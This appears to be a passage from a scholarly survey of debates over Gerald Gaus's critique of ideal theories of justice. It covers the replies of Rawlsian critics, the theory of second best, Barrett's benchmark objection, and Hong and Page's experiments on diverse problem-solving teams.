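Neufeld and Watson, who defend Rawls, complain that Gaus discussed the Choice almost entirely in the abstract. The only historical examples they found in his book were mainly twentieth-century communist movements, which he mentioned in passing. They don't dispute these examples but doubt that anything about Rawls follows from them. They wanted to see a case in which moving toward Rawls's ideal would mean giving up a significant improvement in an existing welfare state. Stone goes further in *Ideal Theory* and objects to the association of ideal theory with communism, which Neufeld and Watson had not challenged.

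Neufeld and Watson also describe how Rawlsians could arrive at an ideal without neglecting injustices close at hand. They start from Rawls's view that citizens who propose changes to their society's basic institutions should offer reasons that other reasonable citizens can accept. To persuade others, a citizen has to describe what the society would be like if it adopted her proposal and people willingly complied. Neufeld and Watson call this "local ideal theorizing." Many citizens want more than one reform, so they should check that their proposals could all be in force together without undermining each other. A citizen who does this for enough proposals will end up with a picture of a just society. Her ideal grows out of her concern with particular injustices, and she can revise either in light of the other.

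One example is the United States. Citizens who object to the political influence of the wealthy, rising inequality and low social mobility might propose public financing of election campaigns, fairer access to education, guaranteed employment, universal health care and limits on inheritance. Neufeld and Watson argue that each reform would be a local improvement by Rawls's standards. Each would also seem to bring the country closer to what Rawls called a property-owning democracy, which spreads wealth and education widely from the start instead of relying on redistributing income afterward. They add that they may be wrong about this and that hard choices will sometimes arise, but they see no sign that Rawlsians face the Choice in any stark form.

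Gaus replied that it isn't enough for institutions to be able to exist together, because some combinations interact well from the point of view of justice and others interact badly. This doesn't quite answer Neufeld and Watson, who could simply require that the combination work well. The order of reforms is a greater difficulty. The three mental health reforms in the earlier example are a good combination, with a score of 100, but two of them lower the score if the country adopts them alone. A citizen can therefore check that her whole list is consistent and still find that carrying it out lowers the score along the way.

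She might avoid the problem by proposing the reforms as a package. A legislature can close hospitals and fund clinics in the same bill, and if people can confidently predict the results, the package is inside their neighborhood even though it changes two things at once. How often the Choice arises therefore depends partly on how large a change a society can make and understand in one step. Packages will help with a few closely linked reforms, but less with a whole economic system, where reformers would have to predict the combined effect of dozens of changes.

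We can also use Rawls's own distinction between a property-owning democracy and a welfare state to construct the kind of case that Neufeld and Watson asked for. Suppose a government has a fixed sum to spend. It could increase annual income support for poor families, with fairly predictable effects, or give every citizen a large capital grant at 18. Income support would do more for the worst off in the near future, but it would make the country a more generous welfare state and might commit the budget for a generation. The capital grants would look more like Rawls's ideal but would be much riskier.

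Neufeld and Watson answer that a commitment to property-owning democracy is open to revision and that features of welfare-state capitalism might also serve Rawls's principles. A Rawlsian could choose the income support and adjust her ideal accordingly. That seems sensible, but if she did this every time an improvement conflicted with her ideal, she would always act as she would have without it. Their list of American reforms shows that a society can have many improvements available that also bring it closer to an ideal, but not that such improvements will remain available until it gets there.

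Räikkä (2017), in *Gaus on Ideal Justice*, questions in another way whether the Choice is necessary. Räikkä, a philosopher at the University of Turku in Finland, agrees that reformers often have to choose between local improvement and more ambitious goals, but thinks the conflict is very often only apparent. He begins with "bad facts," which are moral failings in people's behavior and institutions, such as racist discrimination or bullying in schools. He distinguishes policy claims, which are about how to deal with a bad fact taken as given, from removal claims, which are about how to get rid of it. Both are practical advice for the real world, and he thinks people should act on both in most cases.

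He tests this on three invented cases in which the two kinds of advice get in each other's way:

- A school principal sets up one committee to find ways of eradicating bullying and another to recommend how to handle it in the meantime. She can afford only a few meetings of each, and neither achieves anything.
- One organization campaigns to outlaw a religious sect's abuse of children, while another tries to soften the sect's practices and help the victims. The second has some success, the publicity reduces public pressure for a ban, and legislators become more confident that religious freedom protects the sect.
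- A basketball coach advises her team on living with a violent player, unaware that officials have already decided to move him to another group.

Räikkä says each problem has a fairly easy solution. The principal should have more resources if possible, the two organizations should coordinate, and the coach and the officials should talk to each other.

Only the basketball case is a convincing example of a merely apparent conflict. More money would help the principal, but she didn't have it, and reformers with limited money and public attention usually do have to choose. Coordination might not remove the conflict in the campaign against the sect either. If voters lose interest in a ban because the abuse has become less severe, two organizations that coordinate closely will still have to decide how much help to give now at the risk of prolonging the practice.

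Will Wilkinson describes a political example of this conflict in a review of Gaus's book, quoted in the comments on Holbo's *More On Gaus’ The Tyranny of the Ideal* (2016). He wrote that revolutionary communists opposed the gradual reforms that led to European social democracy because those reforms made things better. They feared that workers would become content with a system that was less bad but still deeply unjust. Räikkä ends with a current example from Serena Parekh's work on refugees. Many refugees spend very long periods in camps, where they cannot move freely or look for work and where women in particular may be in danger. One could argue for better conditions in the camps or for an end to keeping people in them. Räikkä accepts that better conditions might weaken the political pressure to end the practice, and leaves open whether the two aims are compatible.

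In these examples, a local improvement gets in the way of a larger one by changing what people are willing to fight for, even if the institutions themselves fit together well. Gaus's market socialist example leaves out this source of conflict, which may be more common than the kind he described, since almost any partial success can reduce the demand for more. But it is also less reliable, because a successful reform can show people that change is possible and make them want to go further.

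Räikkä's cases also differ from Gaus's in what people are uncertain about. Nobody doubts that a school without bullying would be better than a school with it, so people are uncertain only about how to achieve it. A reformer who pursues a property-owning democracy may also doubt whether it is the right goal. Räikkä leaves it to readers to decide whether his conclusion extends to larger social ideals. In a footnote he suggests that situations in which the Choice is necessary may be surprisingly rare.

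Gaus's own example of a manufacturer gives Räikkä some support, since the manufacturer works on small improvements and radical innovations at the same time. A society can do something similar by funding research on a distant ideal, or by trying out parts of it in a few towns, while it makes ordinary reforms everywhere else. But it has only one constitution and one tax system, so it can't move its main institutions in two directions at once.

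### Must an ideal theorist choose the ideal?

Critics have attacked the guidance premise in several ways. Stone rejects the kind of theory it describes, which combines a measure of justice with a measure of distance from the ideal. Stone argues that no contemporary theory of justice fits Gaus's model, and that Gaus failed to show why anyone should want an ideal theory to work that way. If nobody has such a theory or any reason to want one, there is no tyranny of the ideal.

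Stone gives the example of libertarians such as Nozick, who he believes judge societies only by how far they are from the minimal state. If he is right, every step toward that state is an improvement by definition, so their landscape has one peak and they never face the Choice. But they also have no grounds to object to a step that brings a society closer to the minimal state and leaves everyone in it worse off, such as deregulating a monopoly while leaving the monopoly in place. A libertarian who hesitates over such a step is judging societies by something besides their distance from the minimal state.

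Simmons, a defender of ideal theory, argues for sometimes taking the smaller improvement, and his argument also depends on having both measures. This gives at least one good reason to want a theory of the kind Gaus modeled. Stone may still be right that Gaus exaggerated how many philosophers hold such a theory.

David Estlund, a philosopher at Brown University, is probably the best-known defender of ideals that people may never be able to use. Räikkä quotes his view that it is a mistake to think principles of justice must identify conditions suitable as practical goals. On this view, a theory could be true but useless. Gaus disagreed, and wrote that "to think about justice is to think about where we should move." Dufek and Mencl (2021), in *Na cestě k ideálu*, an article on modeling in political philosophy, treat this as a basic division between Gaus and Estlund. Gaus would have us give up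 the search for a conclusive truth about ideal justice, while Estlund considers finding it one of philosophy's most important goals.

Räikkä cites Estlund's response to Gaus, *The Ideal, the Neighborhood, and the Status Quo* (2017), when discussing how steps that improve justice can conflict with steps toward much greater justice, and again when remarking that it isn't clear whether Gaus opposes all ideals. Estlund need not deny that the Choice exists. If the value of an ideal lies in understanding justice, reformers can take the local improvement without making the ideal any less worth knowing. The argument for the Choice does not apply to this position, because it concerns only ideals that people use to guide reform. For the same reason, the position does not help Rawls, who wanted his ideal to guide reform.

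Holbo turns this into an argument against Rawls, which he presents as his own, not Gaus's. He imagines three mountains. We are on A, C is perfect justice, and Rawls has mapped B, which is much higher than A but well below C because he allowed for ordinary human motives such as wanting more pay for harder work. A map of B doesn't help anyone climb A, and it isn't a rough map of C either, so Holbo asks what use it is. One of his commenters replied that B's allowance for human frailty is what makes it a reasonable goal. That seems the better reading of Rawls, but then he too must show that he can see B well enough to recommend going there.

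Ideals can also guide people without requiring them to accept a less just society along the way. Neufeld and Watson point out that someone may be unsure which standard of justice to use. Suppose she is torn between Rawls's principles and classical utilitarianism, which aims at the greatest total happiness. Even if both landscapes were perfectly smooth, the two slopes would diverge at some point, and a sketch of the society at the top of each might help her decide which to climb. But once she has settled on a standard, she still needs to know which reforms to pursue.

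Wiens makes the most direct objection to the guidance premise. He reads Gaus as holding that ideal theorists must always insist on pursuing the ideal, since otherwise ideal theory would have no point, and he finds this hasty. Reformers might use an ideal theory to learn what they would gain and lose by each route. An ideal theorist who knows this could reasonably decide to settle for the local peak, and the theory would still have been useful because it informed the decision.

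In his reply, Gaus took a more moderate position than the one Wiens attributes to the book. He said that an ideal theorist "need not always choose to move toward the ideal," but must often do so if the theory is to provide significant guidance. Wiens concedes that a useful comparison requires a reasonably clear picture of the ideal, which Gaus thought we lacked.

The break-even calculation helps to settle how much of the guidance premise survives. Reformers don't need an exact value for *p*. If failure would return them to 50, and they know only that *p* is between 0.1 and 0.3, they know enough to choose the local reform, because the whole range is below the threshold of 0.37. But they would probably have chosen it anyway, so the ideal hasn't changed their decision. It could do so only if they could sometimes tell that *p* was above the threshold. If the most anyone can ever say about distant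 worlds is that *p* is between 0.1 and 0.9, consulting the ideal is pointless for reform, even for open-minded people.

Wiens is right that an ideal theorist can sometimes choose the local peak, but Gaus is right that her ideal can't guide reform if she must always choose it. Even Gaus's "often" seems too strong. An ideal that changed only one decision in twenty could be well worth having if that decision was whether to leave a society that scores 60 for one that scores 100.

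## Is a society better when it is closer to the ideal?

Gaus's reformers face a hard choice because they measure both a social world's justice score and its distance from the ideal. If societies closer to the ideal were always more just, reformers wouldn't have to choose between increasing justice and getting closer to the ideal. A lot of practical reasoning assumes that closer societies are always more just. For example, a party that can't get its whole program through a legislature usually tries to pass as much of it as possible, assuming that three-quarters of a good program is better than half.

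### The theory of second best

In 1956, the economists Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster showed that meeting more of the conditions for an ideal economy does not always make an economy better. Other economists had proved that, under strict conditions, perfectly competitive markets are efficient, meaning that no change could benefit one person without harming another. Real economies never meet all these conditions. Lipsey and Lancaster proved that if something stops an economy from meeting one of them, the others, "although still attainable, are, in general, no longer desirable."

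Suppose one company has a monopoly on steel, and its mills pollute a river without paying for the damage. An efficient economy would have neither problem. But the monopolist keeps prices high by making less steel, which also reduces pollution. Suppose too that the government cannot tax or limit the pollution. Breaking up the monopoly would then meet one more condition for efficiency, but the extra pollution could do more harm than the cheaper steel does good.

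Lipsey and Lancaster described the general problem as one of maximizing a value *F*, which depends on the quantities of several goods, subject to a limit *G* on what the economy can produce. At the best point, every pair of goods *i* and *j* satisfies the condition

*F*ᵢ / *F*ⱼ = *G*ᵢ / *G*ⱼ

Here *F*ᵢ is the value of a little more of good *i*, and *G*ᵢ is the amount of resources needed to produce it. The left side is how much of good *j* people could give up for one more unit of good *i* without being worse off. The right side is how much they would have to give up to produce it. If people would trade three loaves of bread for a bottle of wine, and producing the bottle means giving up only two loaves, the economy should make more wine. Lipsey and Lancaster then supposed that an obstacle keeps the equation from holding for one pair of goods, and worked out the best point the economy could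 still reach. At that point, the equation generally fails for other pairs too, even if the economy could still satisfy it for them.

The proof does not require the quantities to be economic goods. *The General Theory of Second Best Is More General Than You Think* (Wiens 2019) applies it to freedom, equality and security, and treats a society's overall value as the product of the three. The paper's numerical example is flawed because the two conditions it compares reduce to the same equation (*f* = 2*e*²*s*²), so a society that violates one cannot satisfy the other. A simpler budget avoids this problem. Suppose a society has three units of resources, and each can provide one unit of freedom, equality or security. The ideal is one unit of each. Now suppose an old constitutional settlement forces the society to have twice as much freedom as security.

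| What the society does | Equality | Freedom | Security | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal, without the settlement | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Keeps equality level with freedom | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0.6 | 0.864 |
| Keeps equality level with security | 0.75 | 1.5 | 0.75 | 0.844 |
| Chooses the best division available | 1 | 1.33 | 0.67 | 0.889 |

In the ideal, all three values are equal. The settlement prevents the society from balancing freedom with security. The society could still balance equality with either of them, but it does best when it balances equality with neither.

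Wiens showed that the theory of second best can apply to principles about how to balance values. Many political philosophers had thought it applied only to institutions and policies. But he also found that it applies to these principles only when an obstacle prevents the ideal balance between two values. With other obstacles, the best adjustments can be the ones anyone would expect. If the society in the table couldn't have more than 0.6 units of security, it would do best with 1.2 units each of freedom and equality, which keeps those two in their ideal balance. If each unit of security took twice as many resources, the society should have half as much security and leave the other two values unchanged.

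Reformers usually face obstacles such as a lack of money or a hostile electorate, which look more like limits and costs than like a fixed ratio between two values. So at the level of abstract values, the theorem should worry them less than its reputation suggests. Its warning is also weaker when the values are separable, which roughly means that the worth and cost of one more unit of a value don't depend on how much the society has of the others. The ideal balance then still holds between any two values that the obstacle doesn't affect. Economists consider separability a very restrictive assumption for a whole economy.

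### Drinks, cars and compensation

Philosophers often use the theorem more loosely, to support the idea that the option most like the best one need not be the next best. Barrett gives the example of someone whose favorite drink is gin and tonic. If the bar has no gin, she may well prefer rum and Coke to rum and tonic, although rum and Coke has no ingredient in common with her favorite. The political theorist Robert Goodin imagined a buyer who wants a new silver Rolls-Royce and can't get one. A new silver Ford has two of the three features he wanted, but he may prefer a year-old black Mercedes.

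Hammerton and Patra, in *What is the Fallacy of Approximation?*, point out that the theorem covers only values that change smoothly as quantities change, so cases like Goodin's are not really applications of it, since there is no smooth path from silver to black. They also think Goodin misread the theorem as proving that the second-best option must be unlike the ideal, when it proves only that we can't assume the two are alike.

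Politics offers similar cases. Suppose everyone in a perfectly just society would follow its rules, so it would not need courts and funds to compensate victims of injustice. If we abolished ours, our society would resemble the ideal in one more respect but would be less just. Estlund gives the example of campaign finance, where limits on political spending depart from an ideal of unrestricted speech. But if some people are far richer than others, these limits may restore some of the fairness that the ideal society would have without such limits.

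Hammerton and Patra identify two common reasons why such reasoning goes wrong. One is interaction, as when a doctor prescribes one pill for a heart condition and a second to control the first pill's side effects. A patient who can get only one should not assume that one pill is better than none. The other is a sudden jump in value. If a government adds $1,000 to the pension of anyone who saves at least $1,000, a person who saves $900 comes close to the target but gets none of the government's money.

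### Second-best problems without a second peak

Interaction also produces the lesser peaks on Gaus's landscape, but the theory of second best is distinct from the claim of ruggedness, because a society can have a second-best problem on a landscape with only one peak. Take a simpler version of the mental health reforms, in which a country can close its hospitals, open clinics, or do both. Suppose it scores 50 if it does nothing, 40 if it only closes hospitals, 60 if it only opens clinics, and 100 if it does both. A country that can make both changes will never get stuck, because at any score below 100 it can improve by making a single change. But a country that cannot afford clinics should leave its hospitals open, even though closing them would make it look more like the ideal.

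A second-best problem of this sort arises if even one step toward the ideal does harm, whereas a society is at a lesser peak only if every possible step does harm, including every step toward the ideal. So a landscape with several peaks always contains societies that would get worse by moving closer to the ideal, but a landscape with one peak can contain them too. The landscape in the example of freedom, equality and security has a single smooth peak, and Lipsey and Lancaster assumed throughout that small changes in quantities produce small changes in value.

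The evidence that real landscapes have several peaks is thin. But a philosopher who doubts Gaus's claims about ruggedness can still believe that some reforms do harm unless others accompany them. If that is true, a society's resemblance to the ideal is an unreliable sign of how just it is.

Second-best problems also arise in different situations from Gaus's Choice. They occur when a society can't have everything the ideal requires, whereas the Choice can arise even when the ideal is within reach, if getting there requires sacrifices along the way. Wiens (2016) concludes in *Assessing ideal theories* that the theory of second best does not in general defeat the view that reforms should aim at the ideal. The theory does require ideal theorists to do some causal and comparative analysis. In the hospital example, they would have to know what closing hospitals does in a country without clinics,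 which a description of the ideal would not include.

Berg (2019), in *Incomplete Ideal Theory*, argues that non-ideal theory also faces the problem of second best when philosophers do it on its own. This makes sense, since Lipsey and Lancaster were warning against fixing an economy one sector at a time. A reformer with a list of injustices but no ideal may assume that removing any one of them will help, whichever others remain. Sen's approach avoids this mistake only if reformers compare whole societies, including the side effects of each change, instead of counting faults.

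### Barrett's dilemma

Some philosophers give the ideal a more basic role than that of a rough guide. They think one society is more just than another because it deviates less from the ideal. Barrett (2022), in *Deviating from the ideal*, examines this claim as part of what he calls the benchmark view, that we need a conception of the ideally just society to evaluate other societies. He addresses the benchmark view in general and is not chiefly replying to Gaus. Gaus's ideal theorist doesn't quite fit the view, because she scores each society's justice separately from its distance from the ideal. Stone's libertarian, who judges societies only by their distance from the minimal state, fits it much better.

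The view rests on a principle for comparing any two societies:

The more just of the two is the one with the smaller deviation from the ideal.

Some comparisons do require knowing the ideal. Barrett notes that a judge who had never seen Charlie Chaplin couldn't rank the contestants in a Chaplin look-alike contest. Sen points out that we can compare the heights of two mountains without mentioning Everest. But we can't say which of them is closer to Everest without knowing where it is, so his example doesn't show that we can compare the justice of two societies without knowing the ideal. That depends on whether justice is more like height or more like closeness to Everest, which no general fact about comparisons can settle.

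Sen's example of slavery doesn't refute the benchmark view either. It shows that people can recognize a terrible injustice without having an ideal in mind, which defenders of the view can accept. Rawls treated the injustice of slavery as a fixed point that any account of the ideal has to respect. A defender can say that the ideal explains why abolition made societies more just, even if nobody needed the explanation to see that it did. The remaining disagreement is whether we need the ideal to state the principles behind our comparisons. Barrett thought the existing criticisms of the benchmark view failed, and developed a new one that he called a redundancy objection.

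The objection depends on how we measure deviation. If we count differences between institutions, second-best cases refute the principle. Abolishing compensation would bring our society closer to an ideal without compensation, but nobody thinks it would make our society more just.

Suppose instead that we measure something that matters to justice in itself, such as how much oppression a society contains. Compensation then brings a society closer to the ideal by reducing oppression, so the counterexample no longer holds. But to measure deviation this way, we have to compare different kinds of oppression and combine them into an overall amount. Once we can do that, we can say directly that the society with less oppression is more just, and we no longer need the ideal.

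A little algebra shows how general this is. Let *d*(*x*) be the amount of some good thing in society *x*, such as freedom or a weighted combination of freedom and equality, and let *M* be the amount in the ideal, which has the most. The deviation of *x* from the ideal is *M* − *d*(*x*). But

*M* − *d*(*x*) < *M* − *d*(*y*) exactly when *d*(*x*) > *d*(*y*)

so *M* drops out. If two societies score 60 and 40 for freedom, and the ideal scores 100, they deviate from it by 40 and 60. If philosophers then discover that the ideal would score only 90, the deviations become 30 and 50, and the ranking stays the same.

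This extends Sen's complaint that a description of the ideal doesn't include the weights we need to compare departures from it. An ideal theorist could offer to supply the weights, but Barrett objects that she would then no longer need the ideal. Stone's libertarian has the same problem. If he measures distance from the minimal state by counting regulations, he still has to welcome harmful deregulation. If he counts violations of people's rights instead, he can rank societies by those violations without referring to the minimal state.

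Barrett also discusses a related argument Wiens made in 2015, that the basic values we use to identify the ideal could rank other societies just as well. Wiens has since accepted most of Eva Erman and Niklas Möller's criticisms of the original argument and rebuilt it. Barrett's argument about deviation doesn't depend on how the ideal is selected, so it could hold even if Wiens's failed.

### The possible exception

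The algebra assumes that the ideal has the most of something good or the least of something bad. It fails if the best amount lies in between. Suppose two societies have 3 and 8 units of something. The society with 3 is closer to the ideal if the ideal amount is 5, but the society with 8 is closer if it is 7, so we can't rank them without knowing the ideal amount.

Barrett calls such an amount a "sweet spot" and says he has never come across a plausible principle of justice that has one. It would be odd to think that exactly 5 units of oppression is ideal, so that a society with 4 would be less just. The best tax rates and speed limits are intermediate, but only because of their effects on things like welfare and safety, which we could measure directly.

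Punishment may be a better candidate. Many people believe that if a thief deserves two years in prison, it is unjust to give him either ten years or a week. To compare two courts by this standard, we have to know the deserved sentence, so justice may include some benchmarks of this kind. But a list of deserved sentences doesn't describe a perfectly just society, which would have no thieves to sentence if everyone complied with its rules.

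### Two ways to keep the benchmark

Ideal theorists can respond to second-best cases by changing the ideal. The philosopher Ben Laurence compares a just society to a body with a good immune system. His ideal society still has some wrongdoing, and institutions that control it. Abolishing compensation would then take us further from the ideal, which is the right result. But a society in which people sometimes wrong each other seems less just than one in which they never do. Laurence's society makes sense as a goal, since people might achieve it, but a benchmark doesn't have to be achievable. Changing the ideal also helps only when the ideal lacks an institution that we need. It wouldn't help a country that can close its hospitals but can't open clinics, because the ideal already includes the clinics.

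The other response is to keep the ideal and find a better measure of deviation from it. This response is more general, since we can always look for another measure when the current one gives the wrong answer, but it raises the redundancy objection. The phrase "approximating an ideal" is ambiguous, as Daoust notes in *What second best epistemology could be*, which applies the theorem to rules for forming beliefs. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz shows how much the ambiguity matters in a blog post, *On Lipsey and Lancaster and Wiens on the theory of second best*. Suppose the ideal amount of something is 7, we can't reach 6, and the best amount below 6 is 2. We should then choose 2, which is further from 7 than 5 is but closer to it in value.

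Schwarz suggests that if we describe societies by their basic goods, each of which adds to the total value independently and is always better in larger amounts, then the best society we can achieve may always be the one closest to the ideal. This supports the advice to get as close to the ideal as we can. But closeness here is measured by the value of these goods, and anyone who knows their value can add it up without referring to the ideal.

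### Is resemblance ever good evidence?

A more modest defense of approximation is that resemblance to an ideal can be evidence that a society is just, even if it isn't what makes the society just. Hammerton and Patra defend this kind of reasoning in general. Someone who reasons by approximation identifies the features that seem relevant to value, ranks the options by how closely they resemble each other or a model in those respects, and infers that the ranking by value is probably the same. The inference can be strong or weak. A heavier piece of plain gold jewelry will usually be worth more than a lighter one, although fine craftsmanship can make up for a lower weight. Weight is a much weaker guide to value if the choice is between a new gold coin and a bangle that belonged to Princess Diana.

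The earlier table of three mental health reforms shows that whether countries closer to the ideal are better off can depend on how the reforms interact. If the reforms don't interact, countries that have made none, one, two or three of the changes have average scores of 50, 67, 83 and 100, so resemblance to the ideal is excellent evidence that a country is better off. If they do interact, the averages are 50, 48, 50 and 100, so knowing that a country has made two of the three changes gives us no reason to expect it to be better off than a country that has made none.

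Hammerton and Patra accept that approximation is redundant for someone who already knows how features produce value, such as a dealer who prices gold bars by weight. This is close to Barrett's objection, but they see a use for approximation for someone who lacks that knowledge. A patient who doesn't know what her pills do can believe that the full prescription is best because she has reason to trust her doctor. If she also believes that the pills work independently, she can infer that taking one is better than taking none.

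A political equivalent of the doctor is harder to find. Philosophers who describe a perfectly just society have to explain why it is just, and their explanation will usually mention values we could use to compare other societies. The analogy works better for a model that already exists. A government might copy features of a neighboring country with low poverty and little crime without fully understanding how those features produce these results. But the government has reason to trust that model because it has worked, and it can't have the same reason to trust an ideal that nobody has tried.

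Other defenders of approximation object that critics have shown it can fail, but not how often. Many of the standard examples involve cars, drinks and pills, and a little knowledge would prevent most of the mistakes. Reformers who know that education, health and employment affect one another can treat them as a single package. A step toward the ideal may also make the next step easier or teach reformers more about the ideal, and these benefits might make up for a temporary loss of justice. These defenders therefore recommend approximation as a default, unless reformers expect it to go badly wrong.

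This is reasonable advice for people who have a fair idea of how the parts of their ideal fit together, and it is true that nobody has measured the failure rate. But people need to know which institutions interact to choose the packages, and Gaus's argument was about ideals so unfamiliar that people lack this knowledge. The possible gains from a step that makes a society less just also concern the ideal's role as a target, and don't show that the society is more just after the step.

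### What ideals can contribute to comparison

Barrett allows that ideals can be relevant to comparing societies. Many philosophers test their principles by seeking reflective equilibrium, which means revising their principles and their judgments about particular cases in light of each other until they fit together. Judgments about the ideal are among those that have to fit. If we are confident that race wouldn't affect anyone's prospects in a perfectly just society, our principles for comparing societies should rank such a society above otherwise similar ones in which race does affect people's prospects. Imagining a society in which everyone complies with a principle can also help us see what the principle requires, without the complications that wrongdoing adds.

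But many different principles would fit the same ideal. Under one principle that fits a color-blind ideal, every policy that mentions race is a departure from it, so a program to repair the effects of segregation would be the same kind of injustice as segregation. The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson worries that people who concentrate on a color-blind ideal will adopt whichever principle explains it most simply, even if another fits their convictions about actual societies better. They need judgments about actual cases to correct this.

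Judgments about terrible societies constrain our principles in the same way, so Barrett concludes that thinking about an ideal society helps no more than thinking about a dystopia. History and science fiction can help too. Even if people happened to be especially good at judging perfect societies by intuition, he argues, this would not give ideal theory a special role, because the point of ideal theory is to go beyond such intuitions. He leaves open that some similar argument could succeed. But where judging a perfect society depends on predicting how unfamiliar institutions would work, Gaus's neighborhood constraint suggests that people are especially bad at it.

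## Can people with different views of justice help each other past a local optimum?

People may be bad at judging unfamiliar societies on their own, but Gaus thought that those who look at society in different ways could sometimes extend each other's view. A reformer may see no way to improve her society, while someone with a different perspective can point out a better society close to it. This can happen because a society is a local optimum only from a particular perspective.

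### The same worlds in a different order

Gaus's market socialist faced the Choice because of how she ordered the possible societies. The four letters in each society's name show whether a market (M), a bureaucracy (B) or a democratic vote (D) controls public goods, private goods, incomes and jobs. The table compares her order with the alternative Gaus mentioned in his reply to commentators. The score of 70 for DMBM is invented because Gaus left it uncertain.

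| Ordering | First | Second | Third | Fourth | Fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | BMBM, 60 | BMMM (now), 50 | DMMM, 40 | DMBM, 70 | DMDD (ideal), 100 |
| Alternative | DMMM, 40 | BMMM (now), 50 | BMBM, 60 | DMBM, 70 | DMDD (ideal), 100 |

In the original order, a reformer who always moves to the better neighboring world goes from BMMM to BMBM and stops there, because BMBM has no other neighbor. In the alternative order, BMBM lies on the way to the ideal, so the reformer can climb from 50 to 60, 70 and 100, and the Choice disappears. The worlds and their scores are the same in both rows. Someone who sees officials setting incomes as the opposite of self-government would use the original order, while someone who sees it as halfway between a market and a vote would use the alternative.

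The score of DMBM still matters. If it were 55, the first step to BMBM would be an improvement and would lead toward the ideal, but the reformer would then be stuck at BMBM in either order.

Describing the worlds differently can change which options reformers think of, though it doesn't make a reform cheaper or win it more votes in the legislature. In the earlier example of mental health reform, a country that had introduced a disability income scored 60, and it would do worse if it only closed its hospitals or only opened clinics. An official who treats those as two separate policies will see no improvement available. But a nurse who thinks about where patients sleep and who looks after them may see a single change, moving their care out of the hospitals, that takes the country from 60 to 100.

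Gaus's Fundamental Diversity Insight is that any one perspective on justice is likely to get stuck at a poor local optimum, and that other perspectives can help by reinterpreting the problem or by making different predictions about how institutions would work. Wiens thought that this conclusion depended little on the landscape model. Gaus disagreed, because he thought it was the ruggedness of the landscape that made people so likely to get stuck.

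### Hong and Page's searchers

Gaus took the formal version of this idea from Hong and Page's *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers* (2004). In their computer experiment, searchers look for the highest value among 2,000 points on a circle, each of which has a random value between 0 and 100. A searcher is a list of three different numbers, such as (1, 4, 11). It checks the point 1 place ahead and moves there if the value is higher. Then it checks 4 places ahead, then 11, then 1 again, and it stops when none of the three numbers leads to a higher value. There are 1,320 possible searchers (12 × 11 × 10) if the numbers can go up to 12, and 6,840 if they can go up to 20.

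Hong and Page tested each searcher from every starting point and ranked them by the average value they reached. They then compared a team of the best searchers with a team picked at random. The members of a team took turns, each starting where the last one had stopped, until nobody could get any higher. These are the average results over 50 trials:

| Team size | Largest number allowed | Best searchers | Random searchers |
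|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 12 | 92.56 | 94.53 |
| 20 | 12 | 93.78 | 94.72 |
| 10 | 20 | 93.52 | 96.08 |

The random teams did better than the teams of the best searchers, even though their members were worse individually. Hong and Page summed this up as "diversity trumps ability." In one typical run, the ten best searchers averaged 87.1 alone and reached 93.2 as a team, while the ten random searchers averaged 85.6 alone and reached 94.7 as a team.

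This is because a team can get stuck only where every member is stuck. The best searchers tend to use the same few numbers, so they get stuck in the same places. Take the ten social worlds used earlier to illustrate Simmons's argument, with scores of 2, 3, 5, 7, 4, 6, 5, 9, 6 and 3. Someone who compares each world with those one place away can get stuck at worlds 4, 6 and 8. Someone who looks two places away can get stuck at worlds 3, 4, 8 and 9. Together, they can get stuck only at worlds 4 and 8. A third person who looks four places away can get from world 4 to world 8, so all three can get stuck only at world 8, which has the highest score.

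Hong and Page also proved a theorem, which rests on four main conditions:

- Searchers never finish at a lower point than the one they started from.
- No searcher can reach the highest point from every starting point.
- At every point except the highest, at least one searcher in the pool can find an improvement.
- One searcher is better on average than all the others.

Under these conditions, there is some team size at which randomly chosen searchers will do better than an equal number of the best searchers from a larger random draw.

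### Is it diversity or randomness?

Page later wrote that the claim was true "just as 1 + 1 = 2 is true." The mathematician Abigail Thompson replied in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014) that the theorem was false as stated and trivial once corrected. It is false because it allows different points to have equal values. A searcher could then move from one point to another without getting any higher, so the third condition would not guarantee an improvement.

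To show that the corrected theorem is trivial, Thompson imagined six searchers, one for each face of a die. Fifty rolls will almost certainly produce a team that includes all six, who by assumption always reach the top together. If the die is instead rolled 10,000 times and the 50 best searchers are picked from the results, they will almost certainly all be copies of the single best searcher. By assumption that searcher sometimes gets stuck, and 50 copies do no better than one. The theorem therefore compares a team that includes every searcher with a team of identical ones. Employers can't clone job applicants, so Thompson concluded that the theorem has no bearing on hiring.

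Thompson reproduced the computer experiment's result but attributed it to randomness, which computer scientists have long known can improve a search. Teams that were as diverse as possible by Hong and Page's measure did worse than the median of 200 random teams.

The reply *Diversity, Ability, and Democracy* calls Thompson's mathematical criticisms "incorrect, misleading, or irrelevant" to the theorem's validity, but finds considerable value in her discussion of randomization. Her account of the proof is hard to fault, though, and it means we can learn little about real groups from the theorem. The experiment is more interesting because its teams were small and contained no clones.

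In *Wisdom of Crowds, Wisdom of the Few*, Grim, Singer and colleagues repeated the experiment 1,000 times with teams of nine, and the random team won 97.6 percent of the time. Unlike Thompson, they think random teams do well because their members together have more distinct numbers to try. When they built teams that repeated as few numbers as possible, those teams beat the random ones.

This result and Thompson's can both be right, because the two studies measured diversity differently. Hong and Page's measure compares numbers position by position, so it treats (1, 2, 3) and (3, 1, 2) as completely different even though both searchers check the same distances. Ten searchers could be as diverse as possible by this measure and still use only ten of the 20 available numbers, whereas ten random searchers would use about 16 on average. A team benefits from having members who look in different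 places.

Grim and colleagues also found that the "best" searchers in the original experiment were mostly lucky. When the values are random, a searcher's performance on one circle barely predicts her performance on another (the correlation was 0.16). They then smoothed the landscapes by assigning random values to only some of the points and filling in the slopes between them. With an average gap of two places between those points, the correlation rose to 0.96, so some searchers could reasonably be called experts. Once the gap reached about four places, teams of experts beat random teams.

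Random teams regained the advantage when searchers could use larger numbers. With a gap of eight places, experts won when they could use numbers up to 12, but random teams won when the limit was 24. If all the members searched at once and then continued from the best point any of them had found, mixed teams did better than teams of only experts or only random searchers.

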